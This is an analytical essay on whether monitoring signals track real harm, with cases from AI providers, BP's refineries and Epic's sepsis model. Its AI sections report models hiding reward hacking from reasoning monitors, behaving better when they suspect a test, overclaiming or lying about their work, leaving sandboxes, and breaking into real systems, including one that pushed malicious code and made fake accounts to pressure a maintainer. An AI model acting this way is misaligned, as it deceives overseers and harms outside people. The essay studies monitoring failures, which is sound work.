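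The published shares for psychosis and mania, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users, are weak evidence that the flags are right. Suppose the average user sends 25 messages a week. If the flags were random mistakes, they would be scattered among users, and about 25 × 0.01% = 0.25% of users would have one. Only 0.07% do, so each of these users has about 3.6 flagged messages on average. Random errors wouldn't cluster like this, but a detector that makes the same mistake about the novelist every day would also produce clusters.

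Suppose OpenAI reported next year that the share had fallen from 0.07% to 0.05%. If ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, the number of people would have risen from 560,000 to 600,000. The company might also have narrowed its definition or changed its detector. OpenAI warned in 2025 that future measurements might not be directly comparable for reasons like these.

Even if OpenAI's figure fell because there were fewer such conversations, the change could be good or bad. ChatGPT might point people to a crisis line sooner, so that they get help before they write anything explicit. Or people might find its new answers cold and confide in another company's chatbot instead.

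OpenAI also reported that responses had improved. It measured how often they fell short of its own standards, in three ways. The table gives the reduction in such responses, with the last column calculated from the published pass rates:

| Type of conversation | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
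| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

All three methods showed an improvement, which is good evidence that there was one, but its size is less certain. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns use an earlier version of GPT-5 as their baseline, so the columns needn't agree. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also warns that error rates in the automated tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

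The live-traffic column is closest to what users experience, but it can include only conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged as sensitive. If those systems miss subtle cases that the model still handles badly, the real improvement is smaller than 65%.

### What only the provider can see

Despite these problems, a provider's logs contain information that nobody else can get. A company that has been hacked can examine its own systems and see that someone broke in, but it usually can't see what the attacker asked a chatbot, which attempts failed, or who else the attacker planned to target.

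In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. An investigator at one of the targets would have seen only one intrusion, and might have suspected AI from its speed, but Anthropic could see that the attempts were connected. It could also see that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by claiming to have found login details that didn't work. This helps in judging how dangerous such attacks are, and no victim could have reported it.

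According to Mishcon de Reya's commentary, the number of attacks matters less than Anthropic's evidence that AI was letting people with little skill work at the level of far more capable attackers. A provider is in a good position to notice this because it can see how much help a user needed. But outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic chooses which cases to publish. It also has a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and vigilant.

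Bans can help even if people move elsewhere. In the scam example, suppose 10% of operations using the provider's model succeed, but only 5% of those using downloaded models do. Then 110 of the 1,500 operations in the second quarter succeed, compared with 135 if scammers had kept the first quarter's mix of models. Monitoring may well have prevented those 25 successful scams if it drove scammers away from the provider's model, even though the provider's count of caught operations fell. The benefit shrinks as downloadable models catch up with the provider's.

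*Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, calls for governments to connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents and their effects. This could give a rough estimate of how much misuse AI providers detect. Suppose a cybersecurity agency investigated 200 AI-assisted attacks and asked the main providers whether they had any record of the attackers. If the providers recognised the attackers in 30 cases, they would be seeing about 15% of the attacks the agency knew of. If that share dropped to 5% a year later, a fall in the number of bans would not be good evidence that misuse had declined.

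## Monitoring the behaviour of AI models after release

An AI model can do harm even when nobody is misusing it. It may give bad answers, claim to have finished work it hasn't done, or break into a computer it was supposed to leave alone. Developers look for such behaviour in test scores, users' complaints and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also run experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour.

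### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August, much worse from 29 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | 4 September, but 16 September on Google's cloud and 18 September on Amazon's |
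| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Claude sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word | 4 September for the model Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. At the time, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that referred to "a small percentage" of requests. But about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as their earlier ones, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

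The bug was in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip, and it existed before the complaints began. Engineers had unknowingly hidden it in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and they removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety tests, and tries them on a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray Chinese character annoys a reader but may not change the final answer, which is all that many benchmarks score.

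An average score can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, Claude normally gets 70% right, and sending a question to the wrong server halves its chance of a right answer. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong server, the expected score falls by 0.28 percentage points, while chance moves it by about two points from one run to the next. If 16% went to the wrong server, the expected score would fall by 5.6 points, but only if someone ran the benchmark through the faulty routing while the share was that high.

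InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that complaints rose, but the problem initially looked like normal variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. The three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples of the faults.

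Much of this was incidental blindness in Bajaj's sense, since a check for Chinese characters in English answers is easy to write. Anthropic has added such a check, replaced the faulty calculation with a slightly slower exact one, and promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints. The most useful change is probably its decision to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error.

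Users' complaints were a better signal than the benchmarks here, even though user ratings had helped cause the GPT-4o problem a few months earlier. But people complain about faults they can see, and they are much less likely to notice that a program passes its tests only because the model rigged them.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one AI system reads another's reasoning and actions to look for signs of trouble. This works only if the trouble appears in the reasoning.

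In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes scores well without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid a penalty like that by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its written reasoning.

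The numbers come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes at length. Google measured three things over the course of the run:

- The frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61% relative to its starting level.
- Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking rose by 26%, also in relative terms.
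- The share of reward hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last figure is a share of hacks, not of all solutions, so it can't show on its own whether hacking became more common. Combining it with the 26% gives a rough answer. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some fixed number of tasks at the start, and that a 26% rise in the telltale features means 26% more shortcuts:

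| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 | about four times as many |

Shortcuts had become more common, but a dashboard that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a 61% improvement. Counting openly admitted shortcuts would have shown an improvement of about 10%.

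The terms fell much more than the admitted shortcuts, which is a little odd. Long discussions of a shortcut may have shrunk to a single mention. The model's early reasoning may also have included many rejected shortcuts, which would count towards the terms but not the hacks.

If a monitor had caught every admission, its sensitivity would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. Using the old sensitivity to correct its final count would have given about 90 shortcuts instead of 126.

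In a similar Google run, after engineers had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. But it is one small run that was not part of any production model, and the 26% comes from features associated with hacking, which are themselves a proxy.

Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not be enough. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found in toy experiments that penalising a model's final answer for mentioning a form of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.) Google's comparison run doesn't seem to show this effect, so the effect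 may depend on exactly what the penalty targets.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake as Google. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed in an August 2026 report that grading had pressured the models' reasoning "quite a lot".

### When a model suspects a test

Developers also put models in invented situations where they could misbehave, and use the results to predict what the models will do after release. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier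 Mythos 5.

But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often generated text expressing suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for cases where the model suspected a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect recognition of the test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

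The UK institute's figure is much higher. In 96% of its test cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

The two percentages don't conflict, because the British one counts cases in which the possibility of a test came up, while Anthropic's counts those in which it seems to have affected a choice. Neither measures how often the model behaved better because of the test. A model may raise the possibility that a situation isn't real and then do what it would have done anyway, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. Even when the test did affect a choice, that choice may have been harmless.

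What matters is the difference in behaviour. Let *q* be the share of situations in which the model suspects a test, *m*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those situations, and *m*₀ its rate in all others. Then

overall rate of misbehaviour = *q* · *m*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *m*₀

If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are equal, *q* has no effect and the tests are a fair guide to real use. If they differ, a test in which *q* is 96% measures almost only *m*₁. The remaining 4% of cases could in principle reveal *m*₀, but they are few and probably unusual in other ways.

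cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published estimates of how often the model recognises tests but little or nothing about how this changes its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the change from outside. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. peralice gave it a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%.

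With *m*₁ = 7%, *m*₀ = 34% and *q* = 96%, the equation gives a misbehaviour rate of about 8% in the test. If the model suspected a test in only 10% of real use, the true rate would be about 31%. The real gap could be smaller or larger. peralice tested only one environment, chose the line that seemed most likely to have an effect, and calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

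peralice's other results point the same way. On a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If so, the large improvement is limited to recognisable traps, and a dashboard built from such traps would exaggerate how honest the model had become.

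Reading the transcripts didn't immediately settle the matter either. After skimming the runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, based on Fable's explanations. On a closer read, peralice found that the numbers in those explanations differed slightly from the ones in Fable's code, and that the difference mattered.

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may instead behave worse than it would if it thought real people were involved, in which case tests would exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

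Another incident, at the UK institute, is harder to explain this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

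Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test could also have either cause. The 96% figure is therefore a good reason to trust favourable test results less, but it isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in use.

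### A search that missed an incident

Developers can also search records of what their models have already done. After Anthropic learned that some of its security tests might have had internet access, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident among them. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

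This was a failure of coverage, so Anthropic expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again, and found no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but doesn't establish that the search is sensitive. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The engineers also designed the search knowing what those four incidents looked like.

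Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosed incidents, rather than to a measured rise in bad behaviour. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a misuse-monitoring classifier that the company had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary.

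### METR's reviews

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is small, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the damage. It doubts that there is undiscovered misalignment partly because tests would probably have revealed it, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

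Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

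It may seem inconsistent to accept a conclusion while doubting the method behind it. But a reassuring result is informative only if the method would have given a different result had the risk been higher. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is higher than Anthropic believes. Suppose also that the company's methods would report "low" 95% of the time if the risk really were low, and 70% of the time if it weren't. After reading "low", the reader should still put the chance of a higher risk at

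(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

If the methods reported "low" only 10% of the time when the risk was higher, the answer would be about 1.2%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, because METR began the review before gaining closer access to the company. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic sent comments, METR made minor changes to the wording and method but kept its conclusions. Anthropic again rated the risk as low when it assessed Mythos 5.2 in November.

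METR had raised similar doubts in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, since the model might have recognised them as tests, and it noted that the tests had missed some misbehaviour. METR still drew some confidence from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

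That was reasonable evidence, but it depended on somebody noticing incidents. An early version of the same model had broken into a real system in January, before METR wrote its review, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. The break-in happened during a test with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use. But it shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed for seven months even when the developer had the transcript.

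The reassurance METR draws from models' limited capabilities may also be temporary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, considered whether Anthropic's models might speed up AI research dangerously. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

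## Why the gap goes unnoticed, and who is required to check

BP's Cherry Point refinery, in Washington state, reported no overdue inspections of its safety equipment for 2002. That same year, BP's auditors found 89 pressure safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels there that were past their inspection dates. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, reported both sets of figures. The panel doubted the refinery's figures, though the refinery may have caught up by the end of the year. The panel's consultants later found more overdue inspections.

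If BP had set an alarm to go off at 20 overdue inspections, the alarm probably would not have sounded, because it would have used the same records. Only a reference measurement could have revealed the problem.

The reference measurement often arrives late or belongs to another organisation. Google left its flu model unchanged even though the CDC's weekly figures showed the error. AI developers often have no comparable figures. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 index of developer transparency, which found that a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the companies that build products on it share that information.

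Outsiders could do some of the checking, but they can lose access to the data. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to track how public posts spread. In an exercise that Rao and colleagues describe, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the one team without them failed.

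Employees usually have the best access, but their pay may depend on the signal. Bejar made this argument about Meta. The evidence from BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is stronger because investigators obtained the company's emails, budgets and bonus rules.

### Texas City's "best ever" injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

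The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's accident investigation, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), reports that managers had been watching the rate of recordable injuries. In July 2004 the refinery told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that this rate was the "best ever". But leaks and other escapes of material, which BP tracked but didn't manage, rose 52% from 2002 to 2004, from 399 to 607.

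Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, since the Baker Panel notes that BP increased its monitoring of leaks between 2001 and 2003. But other evidence pointed to growing danger. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. By August, the refinery accounted for over 90% of that year's losses from fires and similar accidents across all of BP's refineries.

The injury rate has always been a poor guide to the risk of explosions, because it mostly counts falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Suppose a refinery has 30 such injuries a year and a 2% annual chance of a major explosion. Neglected maintenance then raises that chance to 10%, while a campaign to use handrails reduces injuries to 20 a year. In nine years out of ten there will be no explosion, and the injury rate will have improved by a third.

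After three accidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, Britain's safety regulator told the company that it needed separate indicators for major accidents. The Baker Panel concluded that BP nevertheless mistook improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions and leaks, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told Chemical Safety Board investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved.

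Bonuses made the problem worse. Until 2003, BP's bonus formula measured safety by personal injuries and by the share of process-safety tasks (those meant to prevent leaks, fires and explosions) that staff completed on time. BP then dropped the second measure, leaving only injuries, and the share of tasks completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to the bonus change. That explanation is plausible, though this is only one refinery and other things changed too, including budgets.

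Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They said managers paid more attention to injuries than to maintenance because injuries counted against them immediately, while the consequences of skimping on maintenance might come "on someone else's watch". The refinery's manager accepted these findings, but on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, he told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" and praised them for efforts that had increased everyone's bonus.

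Many people at the refinery therefore knew about the danger. A business plan dated 15 March warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Senior executives had seen the survey's main findings in February. The injury rate gave them a reason to discount such warnings, but money probably mattered at least as much. BP had ordered a 25% cut in the refinery's capital budget for 2005, and the manager had been able to reverse less than half of it.

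Other useful information never reached the people who needed it. In the previous five years, workers had filled the same tower beyond the range of its level gauge in over three-quarters of startups. The refinery's computers had recorded this, but operators didn't report it and managers didn't review the records. The Baker Panel found that formal reports at the top of the company combined the refineries' data, so executives couldn't see how each refinery was doing.

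The US workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating on sites where they were high, according to an investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The regulator had made one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

Both investigations recommended that BP track leaks and other failures, as well as early warnings such as overdue inspections. By 2025, the board had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made after the explosion, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). These failures and warnings are much better signals than injury rates, but they need checking as well. For example, BP's refineries counted overdue inspections differently. Some counted a whole system of pipes as one item, while others counted every point where somebody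 should have measured the pipe's thickness.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has it until later. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

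Epic had validated the first version of its sepsis model itself. It used more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

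In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the test covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers defined sepsis much as Medicare and the CDC do, and excluded scores that came after a doctor had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63.

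Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, reports that the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. About 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. At those rates, the model would have raised an alert for about 22 of those 66 stays and about 159 of the other 934. Only 12% of the 181 alerts would have been correct, and 44 stays involving sepsis would have had no alert. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it identified only 183, or 7%, in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

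Epic had calculated its AUC correctly. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. A hospital that relied on Epic's AUC would have thought it was buying a tool that warned doctors before they recognised sepsis themselves.

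A later Michigan study supports this explanation. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model was right 87% of the time when researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the data fed to the model reflected doctors' existing suspicions.

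Michigan's result doesn't apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, so the model matched Epic's best figure in one test and did worse than chance in another. The model may also have got worse over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the model's predictive value had dropped significantly.

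Nobody was required to find any of this out. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* explains that the model didn't need US Food and Drug Administration approval and that no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that changed the definition of sepsis and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper can't have prompted the work, although the criticism may have influenced it.

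Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results largely confirmed Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

Local checks are still necessary. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia set it at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The tests also left out 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients fell ill within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Doctors may recognise many of these without help, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the model will catch 60% of all its cases. The study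 also didn't measure whether the alerts save lives.

As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Auditing a calculation and auditing its meaning

A company can hire an auditor without learning whether its signal tracks harm. BP audited its refineries regularly, but the Baker Panel found that the audits mainly checked whether legally required management systems were in place. BP didn't seem to use the audits to find out whether those systems made the refineries safer.

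The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) did a narrower check of Meta's content-moderation figures for the last quarter of 2021. In an opinion dated 6 May 2022, included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, EY concluded that Meta had suitable controls over how it prepared the figures and had calculated them according to its own criteria. EY gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how Meta had identified and labelled content that broke them.

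Meta estimated that bullying made up 0.05 to 0.06% of views on Instagram that quarter. Suppose its reviewers had marked 55 out of 100,000 sampled views as bullying. An auditor could confirm that Meta had drawn the sample as described, recorded all 55 labels in the database, and calculated the percentage correctly. If the reviewers had overlooked another 55 cases, or Meta's definition had excluded 500 more, EY's opinion would still have been correct.

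That kind of audit makes invented or miscalculated figures much less likely. Meta also had at least two people label every sampled item, with a third to settle disagreements. This catches careless mistakes, but all three follow the same rules, so it can't reveal harm that the rules leave out. To audit validity, EY would have needed evidence from outside Meta's process, such as users' accounts of what had happened to them.

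*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader review, in which outsiders examine both how an organisation built an AI system and what the system produces. The reviewers interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects. Kim and colleagues tried this on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. But they don't attempt to show that better processes lead to better outcomes, so a good process score would not establish that a signal is valid.

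### What current rules require

None of the main rules on AI and online platforms contains a general duty to prove that a monitoring signal tracks the harm. Some come closer than others:

| Rule | Main duty relevant to monitoring | Must the company show that its signals track harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Not expressly |
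| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate models, monitor them after release, report serious incidents | Partly, for model evaluations |
| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Assess and reduce risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, give researchers data | Indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
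| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to establish whether they still comply with the Act. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a provider whose accuracy figures had become meaningless could be in breach. But the provider chooses most of the measures itself.

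The general-purpose code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to a validity requirement. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign promise that their model evaluations will have "external validity", meaning the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. That promise would be hard to keep for a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. The code also requires monitoring after release, but doesn't clearly apply the same standard to counts of flags or complaints.

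Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must take "effective" measures against the risks they identify. It is hard to show that these work without a valid metric for the harm, so an auditor could reasonably ask for one. Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. They could probably meet this requirement by reporting the share of removals they later reversed, which leaves out everything the software missed.

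The Act's rules on data access may prove more useful than its audits. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks and the measures against them. A researcher who doubts a platform's figure for bullying could therefore try to test it. The Commission has shown some willingness to enforce access, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

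The American state laws depend more on what companies already know. A developer can report an incident within 15 days or 72 hours only if it has noticed it, and Anthropic took seven months to find the one from January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter a company from publishing a figure it knows is meaningless, but a company that had never checked the figure would be harder to catch.

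Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own published framework, they will be in much the same position as EY was at Meta.

The federal commitments raise the same question sooner. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before anyone has settled what standards they should apply. What EY examined was also called "internal controls", and a company's controls over a number can be excellent even if the number measures the wrong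 thing.

### Why monitoring standards are hard to write

Even a regulator that wanted to require valid signals would have trouble specifying how to test them. Rao and colleagues at NIST reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted the resulting comments into six kinds of monitoring, covering whether an AI system works, stays available, serves its users well, resists attack, complies with the law and benefits society. None covers whether the monitoring itself is accurate, though the lack of trusted methods came up repeatedly.

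Participants complained that there were no standards for judging monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure. This is partly because a measure that is useful for one application may be useless for another. A hospital needs to know about missed diagnoses and a bank about missed fraud, so a rule that covers both can easily become too vague to enforce. Standards also go out of date quickly when companies keep changing their models.

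Other obstacles are more about incentives. Monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire. Competition pushes companies to release products quickly, and few have much reason to share information that would mainly help others. Existing systems for sharing incidents are immature, and participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

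Privacy is a harder problem because the objection to monitoring is often valid. Checking whether a detector misses suicidal users requires reading conversations it didn't flag, most of which will be private and harmless. Rao and colleagues mention systems such as Anthropic's Clio, which protect privacy but provide less detail.

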